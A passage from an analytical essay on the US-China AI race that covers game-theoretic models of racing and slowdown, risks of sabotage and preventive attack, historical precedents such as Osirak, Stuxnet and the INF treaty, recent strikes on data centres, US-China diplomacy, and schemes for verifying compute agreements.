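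Better safety research therefore favours restraint in this model, because competitors who keep pace with it give up little speed. The reverse holds in Katzke and Futerman's example, where American officials have less reason to hold back as they become more confident of controlling their AI. The results differ because research that makes racing itself safer encourages racing, while research that mainly raises the level of AI that developers can build safely means they lose less by waiting.

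Under the pacing strategy, the leader sometimes stops to let its rival catch up, and then the two advance together. A US president who has promised to dominate AI is unlikely to agree to that. Even in the model, the leader prefers to race forever if safety research is far enough behind.

Hidden progress makes pacing harder still. Fudenberg and Koh consider a delay between building a model internally and releasing it. The longer the delay, the larger the lead a cheater can build before its rival notices. At moderate levels of risk, pacing is stable only if the delay is short. If the risk is high enough, pacing is stable however long the delay, but all-out racing is stable too.

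### When the two governments judge the risk differently

Most of these models assume that both sides agree about the danger. If they disagree, in the simplest model one sceptical government is enough to prevent a joint slowdown, however high the other puts the risk. Suppose that a disaster is 9 times as bad as winning is good, which makes the critical risk 10%, and that Washington puts the risk at 20% and Beijing at 5%. Washington would hold back if Beijing did, but Beijing would race either way. Washington can work this out, so it races too.

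If the United States were worried enough, it might pause alone. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, with the original settings and neither state ahead, a state that rates the harm from a disaster at 10 pauses even if its rival rates it at 1 and races. But the rival would then win 82% of the time, and the risk of disaster would fall only from 15% to about 12%. Pausing alone reduces the risk much more when the more worried state is also well ahead.

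Two frightened governments can also fail to slow down because neither knows that the other is frightened. If both put the risk at 20%, each will hold back only if it sees at least a 44% chance that the other will too. If Washington saw only a 30% chance that Beijing shared its fears, it would race, and Beijing would do the same if it had the same doubts about Washington. Neither could convince the other by announcing its fears, because a government that hoped to race alone would also want its rival to be afraid and could make the same announcement.

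Both governments can believe that their own AI is safer than their rival's, although at most one can be right. Tan calls the extra incentive this belief creates to deploy first the "saviour premium". It equals the cost of a disaster multiplied by the difference between the chance that one's own AI is safe and the chance that the rival's is. In the example with a disaster cost of 100, a player who thinks its own AI is 80% likely to be safe and its rival's only 70% has a premium of 10. That cancels the whole cost of deploying, so the player wants to go first however small the prize. The worse such a player thinks a disaster would be, the more it wants to deploy before its rival.

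Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that democracies may care more than autocracies about avoiding disasters, as they tend to take more care to limit casualties in war. In their model, a democracy chooses less safety when racing against an autocracy than against another democracy, because it responds to its rival cutting corners. It is unclear whether this describes the current US-China race, since the US Secretary of War has said that moving too slowly is a bigger risk than imperfect alignment, while Chinese regulators held back a leading chatbot for about six months.

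Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly see a loss of control over AI as harmful. They cite the open letters on AI risk, the declaration that 28 countries signed at Britain's AI safety summit in 2023, and the safety institutes that several governments later set up. They also cite a 2023 poll in which 43% of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that AI might cause human extinction. This is evidence that the danger is now taken seriously as a subject, but not strong evidence of how much weight either government would give it today. Most of it is Western and dates from 2023 and 2024, before the US government made dominance in AI its official aim. Roussel and colleagues themselves think the prospects for a moratorium currently appear limited.

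## Whether fear of a rival's dominance would lead to sabotage and retaliation

In most of the formal models, a country that fears its rival's lead can only speed up or slow down, but real governments can also attack. When Root gave the players that option, the outcome was mutual sabotage.

Advocates of a joint slowdown worry that one act of sabotage would lead to something much worse. The spiral they fear has five steps, and it could stop at any of them:

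1. One state sees signs that its rival is close to a decisive advantage. It may miss the signs, or see them and not believe them.
2. It disrupts the rival's project. It could instead speed up its own work, copy the rival's or offer a deal.
3. The rival retaliates or hides what it is doing. But it may not realise that anyone attacked it, or may decide that a few lost weeks aren't worth a fight.
4. Each side knows less about the other and fears it more. This need not happen if spies and satellites still give a fair picture, or if the two governments explain themselves quickly, for instance over a hotline.
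5. The conflict spreads to ports and power grids, to Taiwan or to nuclear forces. Either government can still stop, and the danger of nuclear war gives both a strong reason to.

A government that learns of a rival's progress may well speed up its own AI development before it considers an attack. In RAND's *Infinite Potential*, an exercise about a Chinese crash programme to reach AGI, participants first had to judge whether technical claims about AI were true. They often proposed more investment and looser energy rules for American AI companies, and looked for ways to give them sensitive government data. This is only one exercise, but it suggests that alarm leads to racing at least as easily as to sabotage.

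Secrecy can also make a government too confident. Rendall and colleagues point out that if a rival has secretly broken into a state's systems, that state may enter a confrontation without knowing how weak it is.

Attacks on infrastructure need not be catastrophic. *Red Kraken*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a game in which Chinese cyberattacks disrupted ports on the American West Coast for roughly three to five days, while railways and airports kept running. A president could tolerate a disruption that short, but on the first day nobody would know how long it would last.

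### When a state would strike first

A preventive attack aims to stop a rival from becoming stronger later, before any attack by that rival is imminent. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) asked when AGI might tempt a state to launch one. RAND later published a version of the study as *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*. According to Clark (2025) in *Import AI 430*, they name four factors: the kind of shift in power leaders expect, how well an attack would work, what it would cost, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable anyway.

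A simple calculation shows how these interact:

gain from attacking = (*p* × *q* × *L*) − *C* − (*r* × *N*)

Here *p* is the chance that the rival's project would make the rival dominant, *q* the chance that an attack would prevent this, and *L* the loss from the rival's dominance, which is larger if the rival is hostile. *C* is the immediate loss from attacking, *r* the chance that the attack leads to nuclear war, and *N* the loss from that war.

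Suppose that *L* is 100, *N* is 200, *C* is 2, and an attack has a 40% chance of working. If the attack has a 10% chance of leading to nuclear war, the government should attack only if it is more than 55% sure that the rival is heading for dominance. If the chance of nuclear war is 3%, that threshold falls to 20%. If the chance is 10% but the loss from the rival's dominance, *L*, is 40 instead of 100, the government should not attack even if it is certain that the rival is heading for dominance.

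The numbers are invented, but based on them, a spiral would probably begin with something small and deniable. A government will act on much weaker evidence if it thinks it can control the escalation, and it may be wrong about that.

Burdette and Demelash conclude that war is unlikely in absolute terms. The danger is highest if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth, a decisive military advantage and a lasting reward for building it first. It is lower if AI spreads slowly through economies and armies, because a country that is behind has time to catch up.

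They also find that a state is more likely to attack to keep a monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from getting one. This suggests that the leader is the more likely attacker, whereas the usual fear is that the laggard would strike first. The finding makes sense because a state that already had AGI would know that the technology worked and might expect to win. If the United States got AGI first, Washington might therefore be the most tempted to attack, just when Leopold Aschenbrenner would have it offer China a deal.

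Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic who writes the *Import AI* newsletter, sees an awkward choice for people who advise governments. Officials can't prepare for powerful AI unless somebody tells them how powerful it might be, but those most convinced of its power have the most reason to attack. Much like RAND's resilience strategy, the study proposes building dispersed, well-protected data centres with spare capacity, which would make an attack less likely to work.

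Delaney, in *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, is more worried. He starts from a 1995 article in which James Fearon asked why rational governments ever fight, since war destroys things they could have divided. One answer is that each government knows its own strength and has reason to lie about it. The other is that a government can't always commit to keeping a bargain, and Delaney thinks this matters more for superintelligence. An American president could sincerely promise never to use superintelligence against China, but once the United States had it, nothing would hold the next president to the promise. China would have to compare fighting today with accepting whatever terms America chose to offer later.

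Delaney calls the risk of war significant, while Burdette and Demelash call the probability low. Their views may not differ much, since a 3% chance of war between nuclear powers is both low and frightening.

### Osirak, Stuxnet and China's bomb

States have tried before to stop a rival from getting a weapon they thought would be decisive. On June 7, 1981, Israeli aircraft bombed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad, because the Israeli government feared that Saddam Hussein would use it to make nuclear weapons. Iraq had none at the time. The raid destroyed the reactor before it started running. Iraq, which was at war with Iran, did not retaliate.

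Whether the raid worked is still disputed. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, who wrote a history of the Iraqi programme, argues that it drove Saddam to start a secret weapons effort where none had existed. The new effort took a slower technical route and Iraq managed it badly, but a decade later the country was close to being able to build a bomb. So Israel gained time, but Iraq then pursued the programme with more determination and Israel could no longer observe it. Those who fear a spiral of sabotage and retaliation expect much the same after the sabotage of an AI project.

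*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the paper that proposed MAIM, compares covert sabotage of AI projects to Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010 that damaged about 1,000 of the centrifuges Iran used to enrich uranium. Most experts attribute the worm to the United States and Israel, which feared an Iranian bomb, though neither has admitted it. Estimates of how long it delayed Iran's nuclear program run from a few months to about two years, and Iran soon had more centrifuges than before.

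Iran, which had no nuclear weapons, never openly retaliated for Stuxnet. But American officials blamed it for cyberattacks on American banks that began in 2011, and for one in 2012 that wiped tens of thousands of computers at Saudi Arabia's state oil company. Iran denied involvement, and nobody can prove that the attacks were retaliation for Stuxnet. The sabotage also did not end the dispute over Iran's nuclear program. A 2015 agreement did more to limit Iranian enrichment, until the United States left it in 2018. In June 2025, Israel and the United States openly bombed Iran's nuclear sites, and Iran then fired missiles at Israel and at an American base in Qatar.

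China's nuclear programme in the 1960s is a better comparison, because the states that thought about attacking it were superpowers. American officials feared that a Chinese bomb would let Beijing intimidate its neighbours and would encourage other countries to build their own. In 1963 President Kennedy had an envoy sound out the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, about joint action, but Khrushchev showed no interest. A State Department study the next year concluded that the bomb would not change enough to justify the risks of an attack. In September 1964 President Johnson's senior advisers decided against an unprovoked strike. China tested its first bomb a month later, and President Nixon visited Beijing in 1972.

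The Soviet Union considered attacking China's nuclear sites in 1969, after Soviet and Chinese soldiers had fought on their border. By then China had a few nuclear weapons and had tested a hydrogen bomb. In August a Soviet diplomat in Washington asked an American official how the United States would react to such an attack. The Soviets did not attack, and historians disagree about whether they meant to or only wanted to frighten China into negotiating. China did return to talks, but its leaders also left Beijing for fear of an attack, put their forces on alert, and soon began to improve relations with the United States.

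In these cases, states attacked targets without nuclear weapons and only threatened the one that had them. That is somewhat reassuring, since the United States and China are both nuclear powers. The mild retaliation for Osirak and Stuxnet is much less reassuring, because Iraq and Iran were weaker than their attackers and could not do more, which is not true of China or the United States.

The American decision of 1964 also shows a government accepting a power shift that it had dreaded. The United States could accept it because its own forces were much larger and officials concluded that the Chinese bomb would not be decisive. If they had believed that the bomb would give China permanent control of Asia, the study might have reached a different conclusion.

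### Data centres in wartime

Data centres became military targets in 2026, though not out of fear of superintelligence. On March 1, Iranian drones struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and damaged a third in Bahrain. The attacks were part of a barrage against the Gulf states in retaliation for American and Israeli strikes that had killed Iran's Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei, according to a Reuters report in Tuoi Tre News. Iran confirmed that it had targeted Amazon's cloud infrastructure, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*.

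Connor Martin writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine's Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* that Amazon concluded in September that it could not restore data customers had stored only at two of the sites Iran attacked, though most customers had resumed work elsewhere from backups. The Emirates and Bahrain have no nuclear weapons. The United States, where Amazon is based, has thousands, but it was already fighting Iran, so any response to these strikes can't be separated from the rest of the war. Kahn (2026), in *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, reported that analysts connected the attack with AI's growing strategic role, but revenge explains it better than a wish to hold back American AI.

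The October strikes in the war between Russia and Ukraine look more like the third step of the spiral. Russia had been hitting Ukrainian data centres and called this a "forced digital detox". Ukraine answered with drone attacks on data centres belonging to Yandex, Russia's largest internet company, and President Zelensky said his country was responding in kind (Meduza, *Russia called its strikes on Ukrainian data centers a ‘forced digital detox.’*, 2026). A few days later, Ukraine hit a data centre that the bank Sber was building. Russia also continued its strikes, and the state outlet Sputnik counted five Ukrainian data centres hit in October, based on Russian military reports (*Russian Armed Forces Hit 5 Ukrainian Data Centers*, 2026).

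The three Yandex sites will take months to repair, according to RFE/RL's *How Ukraine's Strikes On Data Centers Disrupted Taxis, Shopping, And Business*, and Martin notes that they held supercomputers with American chips that Russia can't easily replace. The Russian AI industry was already short of chips and electricity, as The Moscow Times' *Russia’s AI Ambitions Take a Hit With Ukrainian Data Center Strikes* (2026) explains. But by one Russian estimate, the country was already three to five years behind the United States and China, so Ukraine can hardly have been trying to prevent a decisive Russian advantage in AI.

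In the October strikes, a country without nuclear weapons wrecked some of the best computing facilities in Russia, a nuclear power, without provoking a nuclear response. This counts against the view that no one would dare to attack a nuclear power's data centres. But the two countries had been at war for years, and the strikes were a small step compared with everything else they had done to each other. A Chinese strike on a data centre in Virginia would be the first attack of a war. The October strikes are therefore better evidence of how a conflict between the United States and China might spread than of how it would begin.

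### Whether AI could undo nuclear deterrence

The fear that one country will gain a decisive advantage depends largely on the idea that AI could make its rival's nuclear weapons useless. Fearon's chapter in the volume by Kreps and colleagues gives the fullest argument that AI can't do this.

According to Fearon, an attacker before 1945 had to defeat a country's army before it could destroy the country's cities, so safety depended on the size of armies and the economies behind them. A nuclear state can destroy an enemy's cities even while losing on the battlefield. Fearon compares the old kind of war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins, and a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The side that cares more about the outcome may win even if its army is weaker.

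To escape nuclear retaliation, a country with AGI would need either to destroy all of its rival's nuclear weapons in one strike or to build a nearly perfect defence against them. Such a strike would require thousands of sensors, missiles and people to work as planned, and nobody could rehearse it. Suppose a rival has 300 hidden or mobile weapons, and an attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each one, independently of the rest. On average three would survive, and the chance that none did would be about 5%. If the true figure were 90%, about 30 would survive. The attacker could not find out beforehand which figure was right.

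Fearon argues that a cyberattack on a rival's command systems would not be enough either, because the rival could eventually repair them. The attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before then. Rivals can respond to missile defence with decoys, missiles that change course unpredictably, or weapons that don't fly at all. Russia has been developing a long-range nuclear torpedo, apparently in part because the United States pulled out of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty.

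Fearon admits that none of this would hold if AI could do anything, such as control the minds of generals. But then there would be no way to plan against it, and no government could safely trust even its own leaders with it. He prefers to ask what AI is unlikely to be able to do. For example, it can't predict a commander's private coin toss between plans, and it can't turn a brilliant weapon design into an army without factories and training.

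The argument is convincing about premeditated attacks, because no sane leader would stake the country's cities on an untested plan, however clever its designer. It is less reassuring about a crisis, and Fearon himself expects the greater danger to come from two governments that each fear the other may strike first. Rendall and colleagues say that even unjustified worries about a first strike could make states quick to launch, and that AI might leave leaders less time to decide. A weaker state that was losing ground might even let machines decide whether to launch. The Soviet Union built a partly automated launch system, known as the "dead hand".

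Secure nuclear weapons could also make small acts of sabotage more tempting. If both governments are confident that neither will start a nuclear war over a ruined training run, each may feel free to ruin the other's. Political scientists call this the stability–instability paradox, which they developed to explain why nuclear rivals still fight limited wars. So if Fearon is right, a spiral of sabotage and retaliation is less likely to end in nuclear war, but may be more likely to start.

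### Taiwan

Taiwan is the most likely place for a quarrel over AI to become a war. Its factories make most of the world's advanced chips, and China claims the island and has not ruled out taking it by force. The United States has not said for certain whether it would fight to defend Taiwan.

Robert Wright fears that China might want to ruin the chip factories if the United States drew clearly ahead. But an attack would start a war and do little to stop a superintelligence project. The United States would keep the chips it had already installed, and a project six months from completion could probably finish without new ones. An attack makes more sense if Beijing expects the race to last for years.

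China might also invade Taiwan if its leaders believed that AI would soon make American forces unbeatable in the western Pacific, and that they had to act before then. This would be a preventive war of the kind that Burdette and Demelash describe, although the target would be Taiwan rather than a data centre.

AI's effect on the fighting itself is uncertain. Fearon thinks a state that wants to seize territory could gain from getting AI-improved targeting first, for example if China used it to disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan. He says those forces are already vulnerable to Chinese missiles and that the United States should make them harder to find. He expects the technology to help the defender once both sides have it, because attackers have to expose themselves as they cross open ground. He also thinks cyberattacks could make commanders on both sides less sure that any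 complicated operation would work, which might make war slightly less likely. An invasion of Taiwan would be extremely complicated because it would have to cross 130 kilometres of sea.

If China cares more about Taiwan than the United States does, it may be willing to run a higher risk of nuclear war over the island. An American lead in AI would not change that, so Washington would be unwise to assume that winning the AI race had made Taiwan safe.

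### What could raise the fear now

Two announcements at the end of 2026 gave governments new reasons for alarm. The first came on November 5, when METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* after Anthropic gave it access to internal data. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It thought most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research.

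To a rival, this looks like the start of the process that MAIM's proponents would forbid, in which AI builds better AI. If American developers were six months ahead and doubled their speed while Chinese developers kept to the old one, the American lead would grow from six months of progress to 18 in a year. That scenario is pessimistic for Beijing, because the estimate covers only one company and one kind of task, Chinese developers can use AI in their own research, and they can learn from American models as they have before.

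Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because it could help other developers go faster. That is a sensible precaution, but a Chinese analyst who reads the report learns that an American company is accelerating and that the best evidence of how has been withheld. A suspicious government will assume something worse than the truth. Without the assessment, though, it would have had only rumours and the company's own word.

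In the second announcement, on December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI said jointly that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the American government first, and they did not name the algorithms or reveal their methods. They said the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the newer American standards designed to withstand quantum computers. Three days earlier, the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects American secrets and collects foreign ones, had urged the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to those standards.

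The cryptographic discovery is probably more alarming to another government than METR's finding. METR's finding is about how fast AI is improving, whereas the discovery is something AI has already done, and an American intelligence agency knows more about it than China can learn from the public statement. Chinese officials can't tell from that statement whether their own systems depend on the weak algorithms or whether the NSA could exploit the flaw, so they have to plan for the possibility that it could.

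One of Fearon's reassurances is that nuclear forces could protect their communications by combining strong encryption with printed tables of random codes that only the sender and receiver hold. AI has weakened confidence in at least some encryption. The printed tables are still safe, because a random code used only once doesn't depend on any mathematical problem being hard to solve. A careful nuclear power can therefore still protect its most important orders, but it may have to change its systems quickly. Meanwhile, its leaders will have more reason than usual to wonder what the other side can read.

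The companies did two things that should calm such fears. They announced the discovery instead of leaving rivals to find out, and they pointed to a remedy open to everyone, since the newer standards are public and China can adopt those or its own equivalents. A government with a year to replace its cryptography will more likely spend it doing that than sabotaging American laboratories. But replacement is slow. Even Anthropic and OpenAI, which know exactly what the problem is, don't expect to finish their own switch until the first half of 2027.

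## Whether either government could rely on the other to slow down

A government in a trust dilemma will hold back only if it expects its rival to hold back too. It could judge this by what the rival seems to want and how well the rival has kept its promises, or it could ask to send inspectors.

### What China seems to want

China's main AI policy promotes wide use of AI. The 2025 AI Plus plan sets targets for adoption, and in April of that year Xi Jinping told the Politburo, the Communist Party's leadership, that AI development should be geared to practical applications. This fits Rendall and colleagues' judgment that China isn't yet determined to race to superintelligence.

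Some Chinese companies are more ambitious. DeepSeek says its goal is artificial general intelligence, and in September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, named superintelligence as his company's ultimate aim. Alibaba had already promised to spend 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, on cloud and AI infrastructure over three years. *America First Meets Safety First* (Brundage and Werner, 2025) points out that the Chinese state has also invested heavily in chip self-sufficiency. But the spending doesn't settle whether China wants to build superintelligence, because it would also need chips to put ordinary AI into every factory.

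The steps Beijing hasn't taken are more telling. Brundage and Werner think that if China's leaders saw AI as a threat to the Party's survival, they might consolidate the industry around one national champion. They might also build, much faster than the United States could, a data centre that draws as much power as five or ten large nuclear reactors. In April 2025 Brundage and Werner did not think the leaders saw AI that way yet. China still had dozens of competing developers in 2026, so it did not appear to be running a crash programme.

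Chinese companies have also ordered few of the Nvidia H200 chips that Washington lets them buy. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says this is because they are trying to build their own, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). A government in a hurry would probably take the best chips on offer. However, Bessent has an interest in portraying China as far behind, and Chinese companies have been able to rent computing power abroad.

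China is therefore probably focused more on spreading AI through its economy than on racing to superintelligence. If so, a ban on superintelligence would require it to give up little, but a general cap on computing power would hinder AI Plus. This offers Washington only limited reassurance, because China could redirect the same chips and engineers to a race.

Xi often says that AI must stay under human control, and *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026) reports that he repeated this in Washington in September 2026. He probably means it, since his party censors chatbots and is unlikely to want AI that nobody controls. But a country can keep AI under human control and still develop it as fast as possible. China would also gain if it persuaded the United States, which leads in AI, to be more cautious, so American officials may see Xi's statements as a tactic.

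### American aims and the chip controls

American intentions are easier to judge because the US government says it means to win. Bessent argues that American laboratories must keep their lead because it is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. In September Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

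The US government tries to slow AI development only in China. Since October 2022 it has restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. The H200, a second-tier chip, is the best that Chinese companies can buy with a licence. On November 16, 2026, three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department tightened the rules again, partly to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced chips in other countries. China can apply similar pressure. In the autumn of 2025 it announced severe export controls on rare earths, which are critical to chip production.

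American chip controls work up to a point. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that money had never been his company's problem, but the ban on chips was. Brundage and Werner think the controls have slowed China down but have only delayed when it will have very powerful AI. Chinese researchers also learned to get more out of each chip because of the shortage.

Export controls mostly make a joint slowdown harder. They give Washington an alternative to one. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that the United States may not need international cooperation if export controls and very strong security preserve its lead. The controls also make China more suspicious of any limit Washington proposes, and they push China to make its own chips, which American officials can't count from Nvidia's sales records. But relaxing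 the controls is one of the few valuable things Washington could offer in return for inspections.

Even a real change of policy might not convince the other side. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller warns that reputations change slowly and that foreign audiences look for evidence that fits their suspicions. Racing hard may make it more difficult for the United States to reassure China, but restraint might not reassure China much.

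### From Lima to Shenzhen

In November 2024, President Joe Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, recalls in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (2026) that this simple statement took more than a year to negotiate. Chinese officials are wary of American proposals for reducing risk, and Russia had opposed similar language elsewhere. Earlier in 2024, the two governments' first meeting on AI risks, held in Geneva, had produced no significant results.

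The Lima statement does not limit the pace of AI development, and neither country gave up anything it wanted. The two governments took longer to agree on one uncontroversial sentence than the current American lead in AI, which is four to nine months, so the statement also shows how slow this diplomacy can be.

Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, in October 2025, mainly to calm a trade war. For a year, China suspended its new controls on rare earths, and the United States suspended a rule that would have extended its export blacklist to subsidiaries of the listed companies. The Chinese account of the meeting mentioned AI as a possible area for cooperation, but the two leaders made no agreement about it. The truce did not limit AI development and may even have sped it up, because chipmakers need the materials that China had threatened to withhold.

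The two leaders then met in Beijing in May 2026, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November. In Washington they agreed to hold regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other.

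The September agreement could help prevent escalation, though it doesn't slow AI development. If an American AI agent accidentally broke into Chinese computers, Washington would have a quick way to tell Beijing that it was unintended.

The two governments used different names for the talks. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using the administration's term for AI in general, and said both sides had agreed on the term. The next day China's State Council announced an "AI Dialogue" (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). The difference hardly matters in a press release, but a treaty banning "super intelligence" in the American sense would cover all AI, including every chatbot.

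On November 10, Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. This is the part of the talks closest to a slowdown, since longer tests would delay releases. But either government could ignore the other's advice on testing.

In Shenzhen on November 19, Trump and Xi agreed that humans should be involved in military decisions that use AI. In a television interview the next day, Bessent first applied the agreement to "any military decisions" and then said AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". The second phrase covers much less, because a drone makes a military decision whenever it picks a target, but few single drone strikes count as major actions. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither side had explained how the agreement would work.

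The Shenzhen agreement would restrict how armed forces use AI but not how fast anyone develops it. Bessent said it had nothing to do with the competition between the two countries. On the same visit, Trump rejected global regulation of AI, three days after the chip controls were tightened.

After two years of meetings, neither government has promised to slow down, so neither has a record of keeping or breaking such a promise. Their records on other promises are mixed. In 2015 Presidents Xi and Obama agreed that their governments would not steal trade secrets by hacking. Security companies saw Chinese hacking of American firms fall at first, but by 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking the agreement, an accusation China denied. The United States has withdrawn from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and the nuclear deal with Iran.

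In Shenzhen, Trump told Xi that they would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge" (Ng 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). That assurance would be a poor basis for a slowdown, which might have to last long after Trump leaves office in January 2029.

### What inspectors could count

A government that doesn't trust its rival can still make an agreement if it can check that the rival is complying. The most thorough study of how to do this for AI is by Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*. They judge how well states could verify several kinds of agreement now, and how well they could do so after five years of serious effort:

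| Agreement | Now | After five years of effort |
|---|---|---|
| Share knowledge of AI risks | Yes, within political limits | Yes, within political limits |
| Pool AI resources for a common goal | Yes | Yes |
| Detect and respond to AI emergencies in computer systems | No | Maybe |
| Regulate what data centres compute | No | Yes |
| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

Most proposals for a mutual slowdown would need rules on what data centres compute. States can't yet verify compliance with such rules, but they could learn to, and inspectors might one day do it well. So far, Trump and Xi have avoided promises of this kind. Their Shenzhen agreement concerns AI-enabled weapons, the hardest subject in the table to verify, and neither leader can easily check whether the other is keeping to it.

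Computing hardware is the natural thing to inspect because it is physical. Satellites and spies can show a government roughly how much computing capacity its rival is building, and help it find sites the rival has left off its official list. A crude agreement, such as a ban on new data centres above a certain size, might rely largely on such evidence.

A satellite can't show what a data centre's chips are doing. They might be training a more powerful model or answering customers' questions with an old one. To enforce a limit on training, inspectors would need information from inside the data centre, which they could get only with the other government's cooperation.

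### What a government could hide

Algorithms are much harder to find than chips. A researcher can carry a better training method abroad on a drive, or remember it, and a country that has the method can train a stronger model without exceeding its limit on computing power.

A government could also cheat with models it already has. If AI systems can do much of the research needed to improve AI, they can look for better methods while serving as ordinary assistants, and a rule covering only new training runs would not prevent this. Harack and colleagues say that negotiators must therefore decide whether to regulate training, fine-tuning, everyday use or some combination. Negotiators must also decide whether to cover older chips and gaming graphics cards, as the best gaming cards are nearly as capable as specialised AI chips. Leaving out both kinds of hardware would make an agreement much simpler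 but leave a large amount of AI work unregulated.

How much this matters depends on how far a cheater could get before its rival noticed. In a simple example, this is the progress it would gain:

progress gained by cheating = months before detection × (cheater's speed − agreed speed)

Suppose both countries agree to develop AI at half today's speed. If one secretly returns to full speed and its rival takes six months to notice, the cheater gains three months of progress at today's speed. Under a complete moratorium it would gain six months, so a stricter agreement needs quicker inspections. If the cheater could use AI to work at four times today's speed, it would gain 21 months under the half-speed agreement.

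In a footnote to their chapter in the same volume as Mueller's, Vaynman and Volpe give much the same conditions for any agreement to survive. The cheater's secret advantage must be small and brief. They add that being first to artificial general intelligence must not let one state eliminate its rivals. Verification can shorten the time a cheater stays hidden, but it can't change how much a state would gain from being first. Verification would therefore help most if AI improves gradually, and least in the intelligence explosion that many supporters of a slowdown fear.

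### Checking a model without revealing it

The other obstacle to inspection is secrecy. An inspector who could read everything in a Chinese data centre might learn how to copy China's best model, or which targets its army had asked the model to analyse. Harack and colleagues try to solve this by having computers do the inspecting, in a process that would run roughly as follows:

1. As a data centre works, special hardware records a short code for each piece of data, including the models and programs it uses. The code, called a cryptographic commitment, reveals nothing about the data, but the owner can't later pass off different data as the original.
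2. The owner sends the real data, encrypted, to a neutral data centre that both countries have built, inspected and guarded together.
3. Computers there confirm that the data match the codes, then run tests to see whether the work broke the rules.
4. Only the results leave the building. Neither country sees the other's data, and the inspecting country can keep its tests secret too.

Some leading AI chips can already produce such codes through a feature called confidential computing. Another option is to attach separate devices to the cables that carry data between the chips. Adding new checks to the chips themselves would take years, and a country would struggle to prove that such complex chips had no hidden functions. The separate devices could be much simpler, so the two countries could make them together or test them thoroughly. Harack and colleagues think designing, building and deploying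 these devices might take as little as several months of focused work, but they say many questions remain about using them on a large scale.

Inspectors could check just a sample of the work. Suppose they test a random 2% of the recorded pieces of work and would recognise any part of a forbidden training run. A run with 200 pieces would have less than a 2% chance of escaping notice, but one with 20 pieces would have a 67% chance. Random checks therefore suit limits on the largest training runs, which are also the most important ones for a slowdown to cover.

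The calculation assumes that the records are complete. Inspectors would still have to check that no chips were working outside the system and that nobody had tampered with the recording hardware. The neutral data centre would also be a major target for spies, since it would handle both countries' most valuable models. The scheme also relies on cryptography, in which AI has just found unexpected weaknesses. The new American standards may be unaffected, but both governments would want to be very sure of that before sending any military data.

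### The missile treaty of 1987

Inspections have made restraint between rivals possible before. In the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give up all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By 1991 they had destroyed 2,692 of them, and each had sent inspectors to watch the other do it.

One problem they had to solve was similar to the one with AI. The Soviet Union could no longer build its SS-20 missile, but it could still build the longer-range SS-25, and the first stages of the two looked very similar. American inspectors therefore lived beside the factory in Votkinsk that assembled the SS-25. They checked what left the factory and could take limited X-ray images, which showed enough to tell the two missiles apart. Soviet inspectors similarly monitored a factory in Utah.

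The inspections could not rule out every kind of cheating. Secretary of State George Shultz told Congress that there was "no such thing as absolute, 100 percent verification", but that the treaty's many layers of checks would be enough. The checks didn't have to be perfect, because a few hidden missiles would have added little to the thousands of other nuclear weapons both countries kept.

The INF treaty also depended on Mikhail Gorbachev accepting foreign inspections, which Soviet leaders had long treated as spying. The inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty specified. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned missile, which Russia denied. The United States withdrew from the treaty in 2019. It also complained that the treaty had never bound China.

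AI would be harder to inspect than missiles. There are few missile factories and their products weigh many tons, while businesses all over the world run AI and its developers keep changing it. A country could also gain much more by cheating, as Leopold Aschenbrenner argues, if AI can bring a decisive advantage. The treaty is still a useful precedent because it shows that inspectors can sometimes tell a permitted product from a forbidden one without learning everything about it.

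### The case against relying on inspections

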